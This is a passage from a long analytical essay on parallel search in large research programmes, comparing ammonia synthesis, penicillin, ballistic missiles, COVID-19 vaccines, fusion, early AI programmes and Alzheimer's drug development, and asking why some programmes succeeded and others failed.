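Germany had much of the same science but did not build a bomb. In early 1942 its Army Ordnance office reviewed the work and judged that a bomb was technically feasible, but that it would be costly and risky and would take too long to affect a war that Germany expected to win soon. The government supported a small reactor programme instead. Wellerstein describes this as a decision about resources and risk more than a failure to understand the physics, and argues that Germany's lack of an industrial programme mattered far more than any errors its scientists made.

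More accurate estimates did not make a country more likely to build the bomb. Wellerstein writes that the British report underestimated how much uranium a bomb would need, and that the Germans' predictions were more accurate. The British report helped to change the minds of Bush and Conant, who had been sceptical partly because they understood how hard it would be to produce the material.

The comparison with Germany suggests that knowing the basic physics was far from enough. It is not a clean test of science against engineering, though, because Germany never got a reactor working and so never faced most of the problems that came up at Hanford or Los Alamos. The Germans also had much less reason to fund parallel routes in 1942, since they thought the war would be over before any could succeed.

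## How did parallel search work for ammonia, penicillin, missiles and vaccines?

The Manhattan Project may be a poor guide to parallel search in general, because few sponsors have had as much money or as strong a reason to hurry. Four other programmes pursued several routes at once: the German company BASF's work on synthetic ammonia before the First World War, the wartime effort to produce penicillin, the American ballistic missiles of the 1950s, and the COVID-19 vaccines of 2020. All four reached their goal, but the extra routes helped some much more than others.

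### Ammonia

Plants cannot use the nitrogen in air directly, and around 1900 farmers got much of theirs from Chilean nitrate. Chemists knew that nitrogen and hydrogen could combine to form ammonia, which factories could turn into fertiliser. By 1908 they also knew which conditions would help. The reaction gives off heat, so low temperatures favour ammonia but make the reaction very slow. It also turns four molecules of gas into two, so high pressure favours it. As long as the mixture contains little ammonia, the most it can contain is roughly

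share of ammonia = K × pressure,

where K depends only on temperature and falls as the gas gets hotter. At 500°C the maximum is about 0.13% at ordinary pressure and about 18% at 200 atmospheres.

Chemists could not predict which catalyst would produce ammonia fast enough. Fritz Haber, a chemist in Karlsruhe, planned to pass the gas over a catalyst repeatedly and remove the ammonia each time. In March 1909, according to the Catalysis Society of Japan (2023), he got 8% ammonia using osmium at 547°C and 175 atmospheres. BASF, his industrial partner, doubted that a steel reactor could survive those conditions. Carl Bosch, a BASF engineer, replied that he knew what steelmakers could do and that the company should take the risk.

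BASF had been studying other ways to capture nitrogen, including an electric arc and a process that used cyanides or nitrides. The encyclopedia entry *Mittasch, Alwin* reports that BASF gave up the cyanide and nitride work in 1909 because Haber's method looked more profitable. The abandoned work still helped the search for an ammonia catalyst. Alwin Mittasch, who had worked on it, remembered that nitrides form best in the presence of certain stable oxides. He guessed that the ammonia catalyst briefly forms a nitride, so he tested metals mixed with oxides.

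He needed a substitute for osmium because the world's stock was only about 100 kilograms. His team loaded small samples into a bank of identical test reactors and had tried about 2,500 materials in 6,500 tests by early 1912. Higher totals, such as 20,000 tests, include later work. In late 1909, a Swedish iron ore worked surprisingly well, although pure iron worked badly, so the team added possible impurities to iron and compared the results. The best cheap catalyst was iron with small amounts of aluminium and potassium oxides. This was large-scale parallel search, since any one good catalyst would do. For comparison, Scherer reports that DuPont made 81 compounds in its search for nylon and took five of them further.

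BASF also had to solve a separate problem with the reactor. Bosch's first steel tubes burst after about 80 hours because hot hydrogen seeped into the steel and removed the carbon that made it strong. In 1911 he lined a steel jacket with soft iron, which contains almost no carbon, and drilled small holes in the jacket to let the hydrogen escape. The company opened its first ammonia plant at Oppau in 1913, as BASF's *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant* records, with a capacity of about 30 tonnes a day.

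Before 1909, science was a constraint. Haber had measured the yield at ordinary pressure in 1904 and thought it hopeless. He returned to the problem at higher pressure only after a dispute with the physical chemist Walther Nernst about the figures. From 1909 on, the constraint was mostly engineering. BASF did not need to know how the catalyst worked, and the Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) describes researchers still working out how its ingredients interact more than a century later.

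### Penicillin

In 1941 doctors had good evidence that penicillin could cure infections, but the drug was very scarce and nobody knew its molecular structure. Howard Florey's group at Oxford grew the mould on the surface of a liquid in hundreds of shallow vessels. They obtained about two units of penicillin per millilitre, and a patient needed roughly a million units.

Florey went to the United States for help in July 1941. The Committee on Medical Research, the medical branch of Vannevar Bush's wartime research office, decided to support both growing much more mould and making penicillin chemically. Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, report that the committee at first thought synthesis was more likely to produce large quantities. Its chairman, A. N. Richards, had reason to doubt mould fermentation, because yields were low and costs were rising. Short (2021),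 in *Antibacterial Warfare*, adds that batches were often impure and that chemists on both sides of the Atlantic expected to synthesize penicillin fairly soon.

*The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann 1983) lists nine American companies and two universities under contract to synthesize penicillin, and many more laboratories in Britain and the United States took part. The chemist John Sheehan later put the total at about a thousand chemists in 39 laboratories. It is less clear who paid for the work. Gross and Sampat wrote in 2025 that the committee spent considerable research funds on synthesis, but their earlier paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022), described the contracts as token ones without funding. The companies probably bore much of the cost.

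The chemists first had to determine penicillin's structure. In late 1943 Ernst Chain and Edward Abraham at Oxford proposed a structure containing an unusual ring of four atoms, but the American company Merck could not confirm it. British and American laboratories had been studying slightly different penicillins, which added to the confusion. X-ray studies settled the structure in early 1945. But nobody had a practical way to close the ring without destroying it, and by the end of that year the US government had withdrawn its support.

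Fermentation improved much faster. A US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, fed the mould a by-product of corn milling, added milk sugar, and began growing the mould throughout a deep tank of liquid instead of only on the surface. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* notes that American firms already used moulds to make food acids on a large scale, and Pfizer had been producing citric acid this way since 1919.

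Deep tanks needed a mould that would make penicillin while submerged. Distillations reports that the laboratory asked for soil samples from all over the Allied world but found its best strain on a mouldy cantaloupe from a local market in Peoria. Other researchers irradiated its descendants with X-rays and ultraviolet light and kept the most productive mutants. In *Methods of Penicillin Production in Submerged Culture on a Pilot-Plant Scale*, Gordon, Grenfell and colleagues report getting 400 to 500 units per millilitre from two of these strains, about 200 times the early Oxford yield. Engineers still had to keep thousands of gallons sterile while blowing air through them, because a stray microbe could ruin a whole tank.

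The USDA Agricultural Research Service reports that by March 1942 American companies had made only enough penicillin to treat one case. The table shows later production, using output figures from HistoryNet and a rough estimate of a million units per patient.

| Year | US output (billion units) | Patients this could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 |
| 1944 | 1,633 | 1.6 million |
| 1945 | 7,052 | 7 million |

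The price of a dose of penicillin fell from $20 in July 1943 to $0.55 three years later, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics*.

Sheehan completed the first full synthesis of penicillin in 1957, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using a new reagent that closed the ring under mild conditions. He compared the older methods to mending a watch with a blacksmith's tools. Fermentation remained cheaper than synthesis, but the wartime chemistry helped researchers develop modified penicillins in the 1950s.

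Penicillin production by fermentation was limited by engineering, while chemical synthesis was limited by science. The thousand chemists working on synthesis all lacked the same mild reaction, so their laboratories' chances of success were highly correlated, and another hundred chemists might have made little difference. Backing both routes was still very valuable, because a sponsor that had backed only synthesis, the early favourite, would have had almost no penicillin for the Normandy landings in 1944.

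Parallel search also had a drawback that Nelson's and Scherer's models leave out. Companies had to invest in fermentation plants that a successful synthesis would have made worthless, and Gross and Sampat's 2022 paper cites a claim that this risk slowed construction. The risk cannot have stopped most of them, since Swann counts thirteen companies that built plants entirely at their own expense. The government paid in full for four more and shared the cost of another two.

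### Ballistic missiles

The German V-2 rocket of the Second World War could fly about 200 miles. In the early 1950s the US Air Force wanted a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead more than 5,000 miles. Engineers understood the principles of rocketry, but a warhead heavy enough to be useful required an enormous missile, and the Air Force wanted it to land within 1,500 feet of its target.

Advances in physics made the task much easier. The hydrogen bomb was expected to give far more explosive power for its weight, so in February 1954 a committee under John von Neumann advised that the missile could be lighter and that an error of two or three nautical miles would be acceptable. The planned Atlas missile shrank from five engines to three. H. Julian Allen, an aerodynamicist at a government laboratory, had also shown that a blunt nose survives re-entry better than a sharp one, because it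 passes most of the heat to the surrounding air.

General Bernard Schriever took charge of the programme later that year. In 1955 the Air Force ordered a second missile, Titan, in case Atlas failed, and chose different companies for the main parts.

| | Atlas | Titan I |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Convair: thin steel tanks that needed internal pressure to stay rigid | Martin: self-supporting aluminium |
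| Engines | North American: all lit on the ground | Aerojet: second stage lit at high altitude |
| Early guidance | General Electric | Bell Telephone Laboratories |
| First nose cone | General Electric | Avco |
| First flight | June 1957 | February 1959 |
| Entry into service | 1959 | 1962 |

The two designs had different weaknesses. Atlas's thin tanks could collapse if they lost pressure, while Titan depended on starting an engine high above the ground, which nobody had yet done in a missile of that size. Having two suppliers for each part also let the Air Force move parts between missiles. Thor, a shorter-range missile, used an engine and nose cone from Atlas, and later versions of Atlas used Avco's nose cone.

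The first two Atlas flights failed, and the third succeeded in December 1957. By then the main constraint was getting thousands of parts to work together reliably, which engineers learned to do mostly by launching missiles and studying the failures. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* quotes the management researchers Sylvain Lenfle and Christoph Loch, who say the first ballistic missile projects combined trial and error with parallel trials.

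Atlas was ready first, and the Air Force eventually deployed more than 120 of them, along with 54 Titan Is. Because Atlas worked, Titan wasn't needed as a backup. It entered service only about six months before Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile that was much easier to keep ready, and the Air Force retired both Atlas and Titan I in 1965. Titan may still have been worth building, because in 1955 nobody could be sure Atlas would work. But it was about two and a half years behind Atlas, so if Atlas had failed, the Air Force would still have faced a long delay.

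The programme offers only weak support for Schriever's claim that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He had companies develop missiles, build factories and prepare launch sites at the same time. This saved time, but crews had to modify the sites repeatedly as the missiles changed. The Air Force would also have spent less if it had developed only Atlas and Atlas had succeeded on the same schedule. Schriever might have replied that Convair would have worked more slowly without a rival. There was no slower, single-contractor programme to compare costs with.

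Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2014), in *Using design theory to characterize various forms of breakthrough R&D projects*, contrast the Manhattan Project, which explored several solutions at once, with the Navy's Polaris missile project, whose managers emphasized controlling the design process. Their related paper, *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, traces the difference to how existing knowledge was structured. Roughly, the Polaris team could break its problem into parts that engineers knew how to tackle, while the bomb's designers could not.

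The best-known tool of control was PERT, a method of planning that the Navy introduced in 1958. Managers listed every task and the tasks that had to come before it, then asked engineers for three estimates of how long each would take. They combined these as

expected time = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) ÷ 6.

A task with estimates of 4, 6 and 14 weeks therefore had an expected time of 7 weeks. Managers used the longest chain of dependent tasks to see where a delay would hold up the whole project. The method is useful only if managers can list the tasks in advance, so it does not help much with unforeseeable uncertainty.

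Polaris made its first underwater launch in July 1960 and went on patrol that November. Control was only part of the reason it was ready so soon. The Navy also accepted a range of 1,200 nautical miles in the first version instead of the planned 1,500. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky concluded that PERT had contributed little to the engineering and had mainly protected the programme from outside interference. He also found that the programme's managers paid for competing designs of some parts, so the Navy's approach differed from the Air Force's only in degree.

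### COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Years of studying related viruses had given researchers good reason to target the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. In 2017 a group working on one of these related viruses had shown how to hold its spike in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines give cells instructions for making the protein. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to modify RNA so that it provoked less inflammation, and other researchers had developed fatty particles to carry it into cells. Moderna, an American company, could therefore design its vaccine within days and give it to the first volunteer on 16 March.

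The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, aiming to have 300 million doses by January 2021. It backed six vaccines, two using each of three technologies: mRNA, harmless viruses that carry the gene for the spike protein, and the spike protein itself. The table gives the government's approximate initial commitments, mostly for development and advance purchases.

| Vaccine | Technology | Commitment ($ billion) | First US authorisation |
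|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | 2.0 | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 2.5 | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Carrier virus | 1.5 | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | 1.6 | 13 July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Carrier virus | 1.2 | None; British authorisation in December 2020 |
| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | 2.1 | None; European authorisation in November 2022 |

All six eventually won authorisation somewhere, so the benefit of running them in parallel was mostly speed. The fourth American authorisation came nineteen months after the first. A cautious sponsor might well have picked Sanofi and GSK for their long experience with vaccines, but they had to repeat early trials after using too little of the active ingredient. James Conant had feared a similar mistake in the atomic bomb project, that of choosing the slower method. Pfizer, the eventual winner, took no American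 development money, although it had a large advance order and its German partner BioNTech had a grant from the German government. So some of the useful variety would have existed without Warp Speed.

The six routes all targeted the spike protein, so they were less independent than they looked. Using three technologies protected the programme against problems with manufacturing or with one way of delivering the protein, but it would have helped little if immunity to the spike had not prevented disease.

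Warp Speed also paid companies to manufacture doses before their trials had finished. If a vaccine has a chance p of working, and early production costs C and brings benefits B by making the doses available sooner, early production pays when

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

This assumes that a working vaccine would need the same doses anyway, so the sponsor wastes C only if the vaccine fails. For a vaccine with a 30% chance of success and $1 billion of early production, B must exceed about $2.3 billion. If early production saves six months, that is about $390 million a month, which is very little compared with a pandemic's losses. As with any parallel routes, each extra vaccine adds less than the one before.

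The constraint was testing for most of 2020. Pfizer and Moderna began their final trials on 27 July and then had to wait for enough volunteers to become infected. Pfizer's final analysis had 170 cases, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in a placebo group of about the same size. The vaccine had therefore prevented about

1 − 8 ÷ 162 = 95%

of cases. Better vaccine designs would not have made these cases appear any faster. After authorisation, production became the constraint. Pfizer and Moderna had released about 64 million doses by the end of January, far short of the 300 million target.

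### What the four programmes had in common

In all four programmes, researchers could measure progress long before they had a finished product. Mittasch could measure the percentage of ammonia in a gas, and the Peoria laboratory could measure units of penicillin per millilitre. Missile engineers could see how far a rocket flew, and vaccine developers could measure antibodies after a few weeks. Sponsors could therefore add or drop routes based on evidence instead of on which ones experts favoured.

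The programmes also began with most of the science they needed. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) quotes James Conant, who wrote of the Second World War that "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". Penicillin synthesis was the main exception, and it was also the clearest failure among the routes. This suggests that parallel routes work better when the remaining problems are mostly engineering, though one exception is weak evidence.

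A more general problem, as with Project Hindsight, is that historians mostly choose programmes that succeeded. If 80% of all crash programmes ran several routes and this made no difference to their chances, about 80% of the successful ones would still have run several routes. To tell whether parallel search helped, we also need to know how often failed programmes used it. Gross and Sampat ask in their 2021 paper whether there are examples of failed crisis programmes and what people could learn from them, and Scherer found no systematic evidence of how widely sponsors use parallel routes.

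### The wider wartime record

Bush's wartime office is a useful case because it ran dozens of programmes and kept records of the disappointing ones. It spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts. Gross and Sampat (2022) found that its managers used parallel search in only some programmes. They pursued competing approaches to atomic fission, malaria drugs and, to some extent, penicillin, because they were very unsure what would work.

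Work on radar proceeded mostly in sequence. Much of the basic science was known, and Britain had supplied the crucial component, the cavity magnetron, which generates powerful microwaves. The main task was to keep improving the equipment. The office therefore concentrated the work in one laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which grew to nearly 4,000 people and worked on more than 100 radar systems. When someone suggested dividing the work among several universities, officials decided that this would make it less efficient.

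The search for malaria drugs was the largest by number of candidates. Japan's capture of Java in 1942 had cut off most of the supply of quinine, the standard treatment. American researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and about 80 in people. One of them, chloroquine, became an extremely important drug, but only after the war. Atabrine, which was already on sale before the war, was the drug that protected soldiers. Its side effects had made them reluctant to take it, and researchers had to establish that it was safe and effective. Protecting soldiers therefore depended on reliable information about an existing drug, which testing thousands of new compounds could not provide.

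Gross and Sampat (2025) assembled records of all 590 medical research contracts and described the wartime results as mixed. However, NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* reports that, decades later, there was still about 60% more research in new subjects that the programme had supported and almost 20% more in established ones. These estimates come from comparisons with subjects that received no wartime support, and officials may have chosen subjects that were about to grow anyway.

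The estimates also cover the whole programme, including its money, coordination and urgency, so they do not isolate the effect of running routes in parallel. Comparing the success rates of the parallel and sequential programmes would not isolate it either, because officials used parallel routes for the problems they found most uncertain. Those programmes could have failed more often than radar even if the extra routes helped a great deal.

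## Why have some large programmes failed despite money and several routes?

Controlled fusion, early artificial intelligence and drugs for Alzheimer's disease all received large sums, and researchers in each field tried more than one route. Yet sponsors waited decades for results they had expected within years, and are still waiting for some of them. These three fields were hand-picked, so they are no guide to how often large programmes fail, but they can show what went wrong and whether more money or more routes would have helped.

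### Controlled fusion

Fusion releases energy by merging light atomic nuclei, as happens in the Sun. Since about 1950 physicists have tried to control it well enough to generate electricity. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It has to be hotter than about 100 million degrees, and by then it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Physicists compare experiments by their

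triple product = density × temperature × confinement time,

where the confinement time is roughly how long the plasma keeps its heat. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, point out that a longer confinement time can make up for a lower density, but neither can make up for a low temperature. One experiment at Sandia National Laboratories reached a triple product that would mean break-even in a hotter plasma, but its fuel was only at about 30 million degrees.

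A simpler measure is the gain, the energy fusion releases divided by the energy that reaches the fuel. At break-even the gain is 1. The table shows the five main routes.

| Route | Method | Main early obstacle | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinch | A current through the plasma squeezes it | The plasma buckles and breaks up | No break-even |
| Mirror | Strong magnetic fields at both ends of a tube reflect particles | Plasma leaks out of the ends | No break-even |
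| Stellarator | Twisted coils hold a ring of plasma | Rapid loss of plasma; intricate coils | No break-even |
| Tokamak | Coils and a current in the plasma hold a ring of plasma | Turbulence; sudden collapse of the current | Gain of about two-thirds in 1997 |
| Laser | Laser energy crushes a tiny capsule of fuel | Uneven compression | Gain of 4.13 in 2025 |

The early setbacks came mostly from physics. In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA, a large pinch machine, had probably achieved fusion. They withdrew the claim a few months later, after finding that plasma instabilities had produced the neutrons they detected. Stellarators at Princeton lost plasma much faster than theorists had hoped. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that a tokamak had held a plasma at about 10 million degrees, and a visiting British team confirmed this the next year. Laboratories around the world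 then switched to tokamaks. Researchers had no complete theory of how heat escapes from a tokamak, so they designed larger machines with formulas fitted to data from smaller ones, much as aircraft designers had relied on tables of propeller tests.

This worked well for about thirty years. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024) notes that the triple product of tokamaks rose about as fast as the number of circuits on a computer chip, until it peaked in about 2000. It also points out that chip makers had a competitive product to sell at every stage. Fusion's sponsors, by contrast, had to pay for all of the development before anyone could sell electricity.

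The tokamak records that Wurzel and Hsu list for triple product and gain date from 1996 and 1997. The Joint European Torus, a tokamak in England, produced more fusion energy per experiment in 2021 and 2023 than any machine had before, but at gains of only 0.33 and 0.37. Its operators were preparing for ITER rather than trying for a record gain. ITER is an international tokamak in France that should turn 50 megawatts of heating into 500 megawatts of fusion power, a gain of 10. Its members agreed to build it in 2006 and hoped to start it about ten years later. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034 and full operation with deuterium and tritium to 2039. Engineering problems caused much of the delay. For example, large sections of the vacuum vessel did not fit together accurately enough to weld, and cooling pipes cracked.

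The National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers, had a different problem. Its operators finished the machine in 2009, at a cost of about $3.5 billion, and planned to pass break-even by 2012. They missed that target because the capsules did not collapse as evenly as computer models had predicted. After ten more years of changes to the capsules and the laser pulse, they reached a gain of 1.5 in December 2022. Wurzel and Hsu report that the facility reached 4.13 in April 2025.

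This gain counts only the laser light that enters the target as input. The lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules of electricity to deliver about 2, so at a gain of 4.13 the fuel releases less than 3% of the electricity used. A laser power plant would need higher gains and much more efficient lasers that could fire several times a second.

In August 2026 the National Ignition Facility was still the only machine that had passed break-even, according to Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*. Shankland was writing for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that expects its tokamak SPARC to be the second. The company had raised another $1 billion the month before (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). Gibney (2026), in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*, put private investment in fusion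 at almost $10 billion over ten years. Several companies promise commercial plants by the early 2030s, and Helion has promised Microsoft electricity by 2028. Some researchers Gibney cites want to see results from a working reactor first, and say that major engineering problems remain.

For tokamaks, the constraint has moved a long way from physics towards engineering. Designers still need materials that can survive years of neutron bombardment, and a way to breed tritium inside the plant. Less developed routes still have basic problems with plasma physics. When the company General Fusion used explosives to compress a plasma, the plasma's density rose almost 200-fold, but its temperature barely changed. The compression took 139 millionths of a second, but the electrons lost their heat in about 50.

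### Early AI programmes

Governments funded three large efforts to build intelligent machines between 1971 and 1993. The spending figures are approximate.

| Programme | Years | Spending | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US speech understanding programme | 1971–76 | $15 million | Understand connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary | One system met the target; no practical product |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | 1982–92 | $400 million | Computers that reason and converse | Fast machines for logic programs; few users |
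| US Strategic Computing programme | 1983–93 | $1 billion | Machine intelligence for military use | Useful components; no machine intelligence |

The speech programme was the best designed as a parallel search. Its sponsor, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), funded several contractors to meet one set of targets within five years. According to Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, a designer faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, which made millions of systems possible, and the decisions affected one another. His group at Carnegie Mellon University therefore built several rough systems that it intended to throw away.

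One system, Hearsay-I, followed the most promising interpretation of a sentence first. It was fairly fast but got 69% of sentences wrong. Another, Dragon, stored every permitted sentence in a single network of sounds and searched all the paths through it. It got 51% wrong and ran 5 to 10 times more slowly. The group then combined the two approaches in Harpy, which kept Dragon's kind of network but at each step dropped every path that was not close to the best one. In 1976 Harpy handled 1,011 words and misunderstood 5% of sentences, against a target of less than 10%.

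The test was easier than it sounds. Each of Harpy's five speakers read training sentences to it beforehand, and its artificial grammar allowed an average of only about 33 words at each point in a sentence. In his 1977 review of the programme, the speech scientist Dennis Klatt reported a score of 44% for the system built by the contractor Bolt Beranek and Newman. That system's grammar allowed nearly 200 words at each point, so its score is hard to compare with Harpy's. Harpy also needed more than a minute of computing for each second of speech. ARPA did not fund the follow-on programme that researchers wanted.

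*A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) lists what researchers lacked in 1976, most importantly statistical learning methods, computing power and large collections of recorded speech and text. Many experts had expected to need AI breakthroughs that would let programs use knowledge of grammar and meaning. The hidden Markov model, a simpler approach related to Dragon's, worked instead. It treats speech as the observable result of a hidden sequence of states and estimates the probabilities from recordings. Linguists and AI researchers doubted that anything so simple could represent language.

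In 1976 Reddy predicted a $20,000 speech recognition system within ten years. It took longer, but phones eventually offered much more capable speech recognition at no extra charge. By 2014 developers were training recognisers on thousands of hours of speech and trillions of words of text. Vocabularies had grown from thousands of words to millions, and deep neural networks were reducing errors further.

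Japan's Fifth Generation project concentrated on one approach, logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. Its leaders designed a language and special hardware around this approach, and built machines with hundreds of processors that ran logic programs very fast. But ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted special ones. Faster inference also did not help much when nobody had written down the knowledge a program needed to hold a conversation.

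The Strategic Computing programme was partly a response to Japan's programme. DARPA (formerly ARPA) paid for chips, parallel computers and AI software at the same time, and expected to combine them in a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) write that it succeeded technically in several fields but never achieved machine intelligence, partly because its managers could not coordinate so many lines of research. In this respect it was more like divided labour than parallel search, since the vehicle needed vision, planning and computers that all worked.

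In 1985 the vehicle drove about a kilometre of road at roughly walking pace. Twenty years later, five driverless cars finished a 132-mile desert course in a DARPA race. They had satellite navigation, laser sensors and far more computing power, and the winner's software had learned partly from data. The Japanese and American programmes both relied heavily on the assumption that people could write down most of the knowledge an intelligent machine needs, so their chances of success were correlated even though they looked like rivals.

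### Alzheimer's drugs

Alzheimer's disease gradually destroys memory and the ability to live independently. Patients' brains contain clumps, or plaques, of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid, and tangles of another protein, tau. According to the amyloid hypothesis, the build-up of amyloid sets off the rest of the disease, so removing or preventing it should slow the decline. Researchers had good reason to believe this, because members of some families with mutations that increase amyloid production develop the disease unusually young.

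*Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* (Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong, 2014) counted 413 trials of 244 compounds between 2002 and 2012. Regulators approved only memantine, which treats symptoms, and no drug meant to slow the disease succeeded. The paper calculates a failure rate of 99.6%, leaving out the 14 compounds still in final-stage trials. That rate is somewhat too high, because it appears to count some compounds still in earlier trials as failures.

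The paper reports that 70 of 146 compounds in development, or 48%, targeted amyloid, and only 13 targeted tau. Its text also gives a higher figure for amyloid, 145 of 221 trials of disease-slowing drugs, or 65.6%. That figure looks less reliable, because the paper's table gives 145 as the number of trials of small molecules, whatever their target.

The amyloid drugs included vaccines, antibodies that cleared amyloid, and drugs that blocked the enzymes that produce it. This variety protected companies against problems with one type of drug, but not against the possibility that removing amyloid helps patients very little. *Unraveling the Gordian knot*, a review of the genetics and the trials, describes three antibodies and several enzyme blockers that failed in turn. Some had reduced amyloid in the brain without slowing the patients' decline.

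How much such failures count against the hypothesis depends on how well each drug tested it. Suppose the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being right, and each drug has a 20% chance of success if it is. Ten failures would then reduce the hypothesis's chance of being right to about 10%. But if the drugs were poor, and each had only a 2% chance of success even with the right hypothesis, ten failures would reduce it only to 45%.

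Defenders of the hypothesis make essentially this argument. *If amyloid drives Alzheimer disease*, a 2022 article, lists early drugs that hardly entered the brain, showed no sign of lowering amyloid, or had side effects that limited the dose. Some trials also enrolled the wrong people. *Alzheimer's disease*, a review of amyloid-based treatments, quotes an estimate that, before brain scans became compulsory, up to about a quarter of trial patients had no amyloid build-up.

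Two antibodies then succeeded by regulators' standards. The United States gave full approval to lecanemab in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024. The table compares their main trials with a trial of diranersen, a newer drug that reduces the production of tau. All three trials measured the severity of patients' dementia on an 18-point scale.

| Drug | Target | Length of trial | Difference from placebo (points) | Reduction in decline |
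|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | Amyloid | 18 months | 0.45 | 27% |
| Donanemab | Amyloid | 76 weeks | 0.70 | 29% |
| Diranersen, 60 mg | Tau | 96 weeks | 1.09 | 38% |

In lecanemab's trial, patients on placebo worsened by 1.66 points in 18 months, so the 0.45-point difference equals a delay of about five months. Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* (2026) reviewed 17 trials with 20,342 patients and called the average effect of these antibodies on memory and dementia severity "trivial". About 119 in every 1,000 treated patients had brain swelling, compared with 12 in every 1,000 on placebo. However, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that failed or that companies withdrew, so the average probably understates the effect of the two approved drugs.

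The benefit might also grow with time. The makers of lecanemab reported a gap of 2.05 points after five years, according to EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026). But the placebo group had ended at 18 months, so they compared their patients with people from other studies, who may have differed in ways that affected the gap.

The diranersen figures reported in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) come from the best-performing dose in a mid-stage trial, and picking the best of several doses tends to exaggerate an effect. If a larger trial confirms the result, it will show what companies gained by continuing to pursue a route other than amyloid, and suggest that they should have invested more in it earlier.

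The focus on amyloid cannot fully explain the failures, though. Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, classified 497 mid- and late-stage trials from 2010 to 2026 and found that only 31% targeted amyloid, although 11 of the 12 largest did. Nearly all the drugs aimed at inflammation, metabolism and connections between nerve cells failed too. Guth mostly blames institutions, including companies reluctant to abandon earlier investments and grant reviewers who had built their careers on amyloid. That may explain why so many companies chose amyloid, but not why drugs with other targets also failed.

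Those alternatives may have shared a different assumption, that drugs can work after symptoms appear. Most trials treated people who already had symptoms, while Guth cites evidence that the brain starts to change 15 to 25 years earlier. If treatment must start before much damage has occurred, an amyloid drug and an inflammation drug could fail for the same reason. A sponsor that looked only at the drugs' targets would have thought these routes were independent.

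### Five causes of failure

The main problem for early fusion machines was that researchers did not understand the underlying science well enough, and this is probably still the main problem for Alzheimer's disease. The thousand chemists who could not synthesise penicillin in the 1940s failed for much the same reason. The usual sign of this problem is that a device or drug works as designed but does not bring the expected benefit, as when an antibody clears amyloid and patients keep declining. Trying more routes may lead a sponsor to the answer by chance, but finding out why the last one failed is much more useful.

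In Alzheimer's research and the AI programmes of the 1980s, the search was narrower than it looked because different routes shared the same assumptions. Unlike a lack of understanding, this problem can be partly corrected without new science if a sponsor funds a route that would still work if the shared assumption were false. Laser fusion was such a route, since it does not depend on holding a plasma in a magnetic field for long. Work on it continued largely because the US government wanted it for nuclear weapons research, just as work on thermal diffusion had continued during the Manhattan Project because of the Navy's interest in submarines.

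The lack of a cheap, early test made both problems worse. Cummings and colleagues found that trials of disease-slowing drugs averaged 48 weeks in the middle stage and 91 weeks in the final stage, excluding recruitment. Alwin Mittasch's team at BASF ran 6,500 catalyst tests in about the time one Alzheimer's drug needs for those two trials. Companies could measure amyloid much sooner, but it was a poor guide to whether patients would benefit. The speech programme, by contrast, had a quick, clear test, but a system could pass it without being close to practical use.

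Early commitment to one design did the most damage to the Fifth Generation project, because its leaders had built their choice into hardware and could not easily change it when ordinary computers caught up. Fusion is a less clear case. Laboratories had good evidence for switching to tokamaks in 1969, and tokamaks improved greatly. But the United States later cut back its other magnetic routes sharply. In 1986 it finished a mirror machine that cost about $370 million and shut it down without running an experiment. Stellarator News (1995) described the country's most recent stellarator as "prematurely retired", when Japan was building one for about $1 billion.

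Sometimes the route is sound but needs something from another field. Speech recognition needed cheap computing and recorded speech, and Alzheimer's trials needed brain scans to select the right patients. Fusion may turn out to be another case. For a given shape of tokamak and a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure,

fusion power per unit of volume ∝ (magnetic field)⁴,

so doubling the field gives 16 times the power. SPARC's designers can use a much stronger field than ITER's because they have a newer type of superconductor, which companies could not make in useful lengths when ITER's designers chose their magnets. A fusion programme in the 1980s could hardly have bought that superconductor at any price, since physicists discovered the family of materials only in 1986.

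### Too little money, or too little time?

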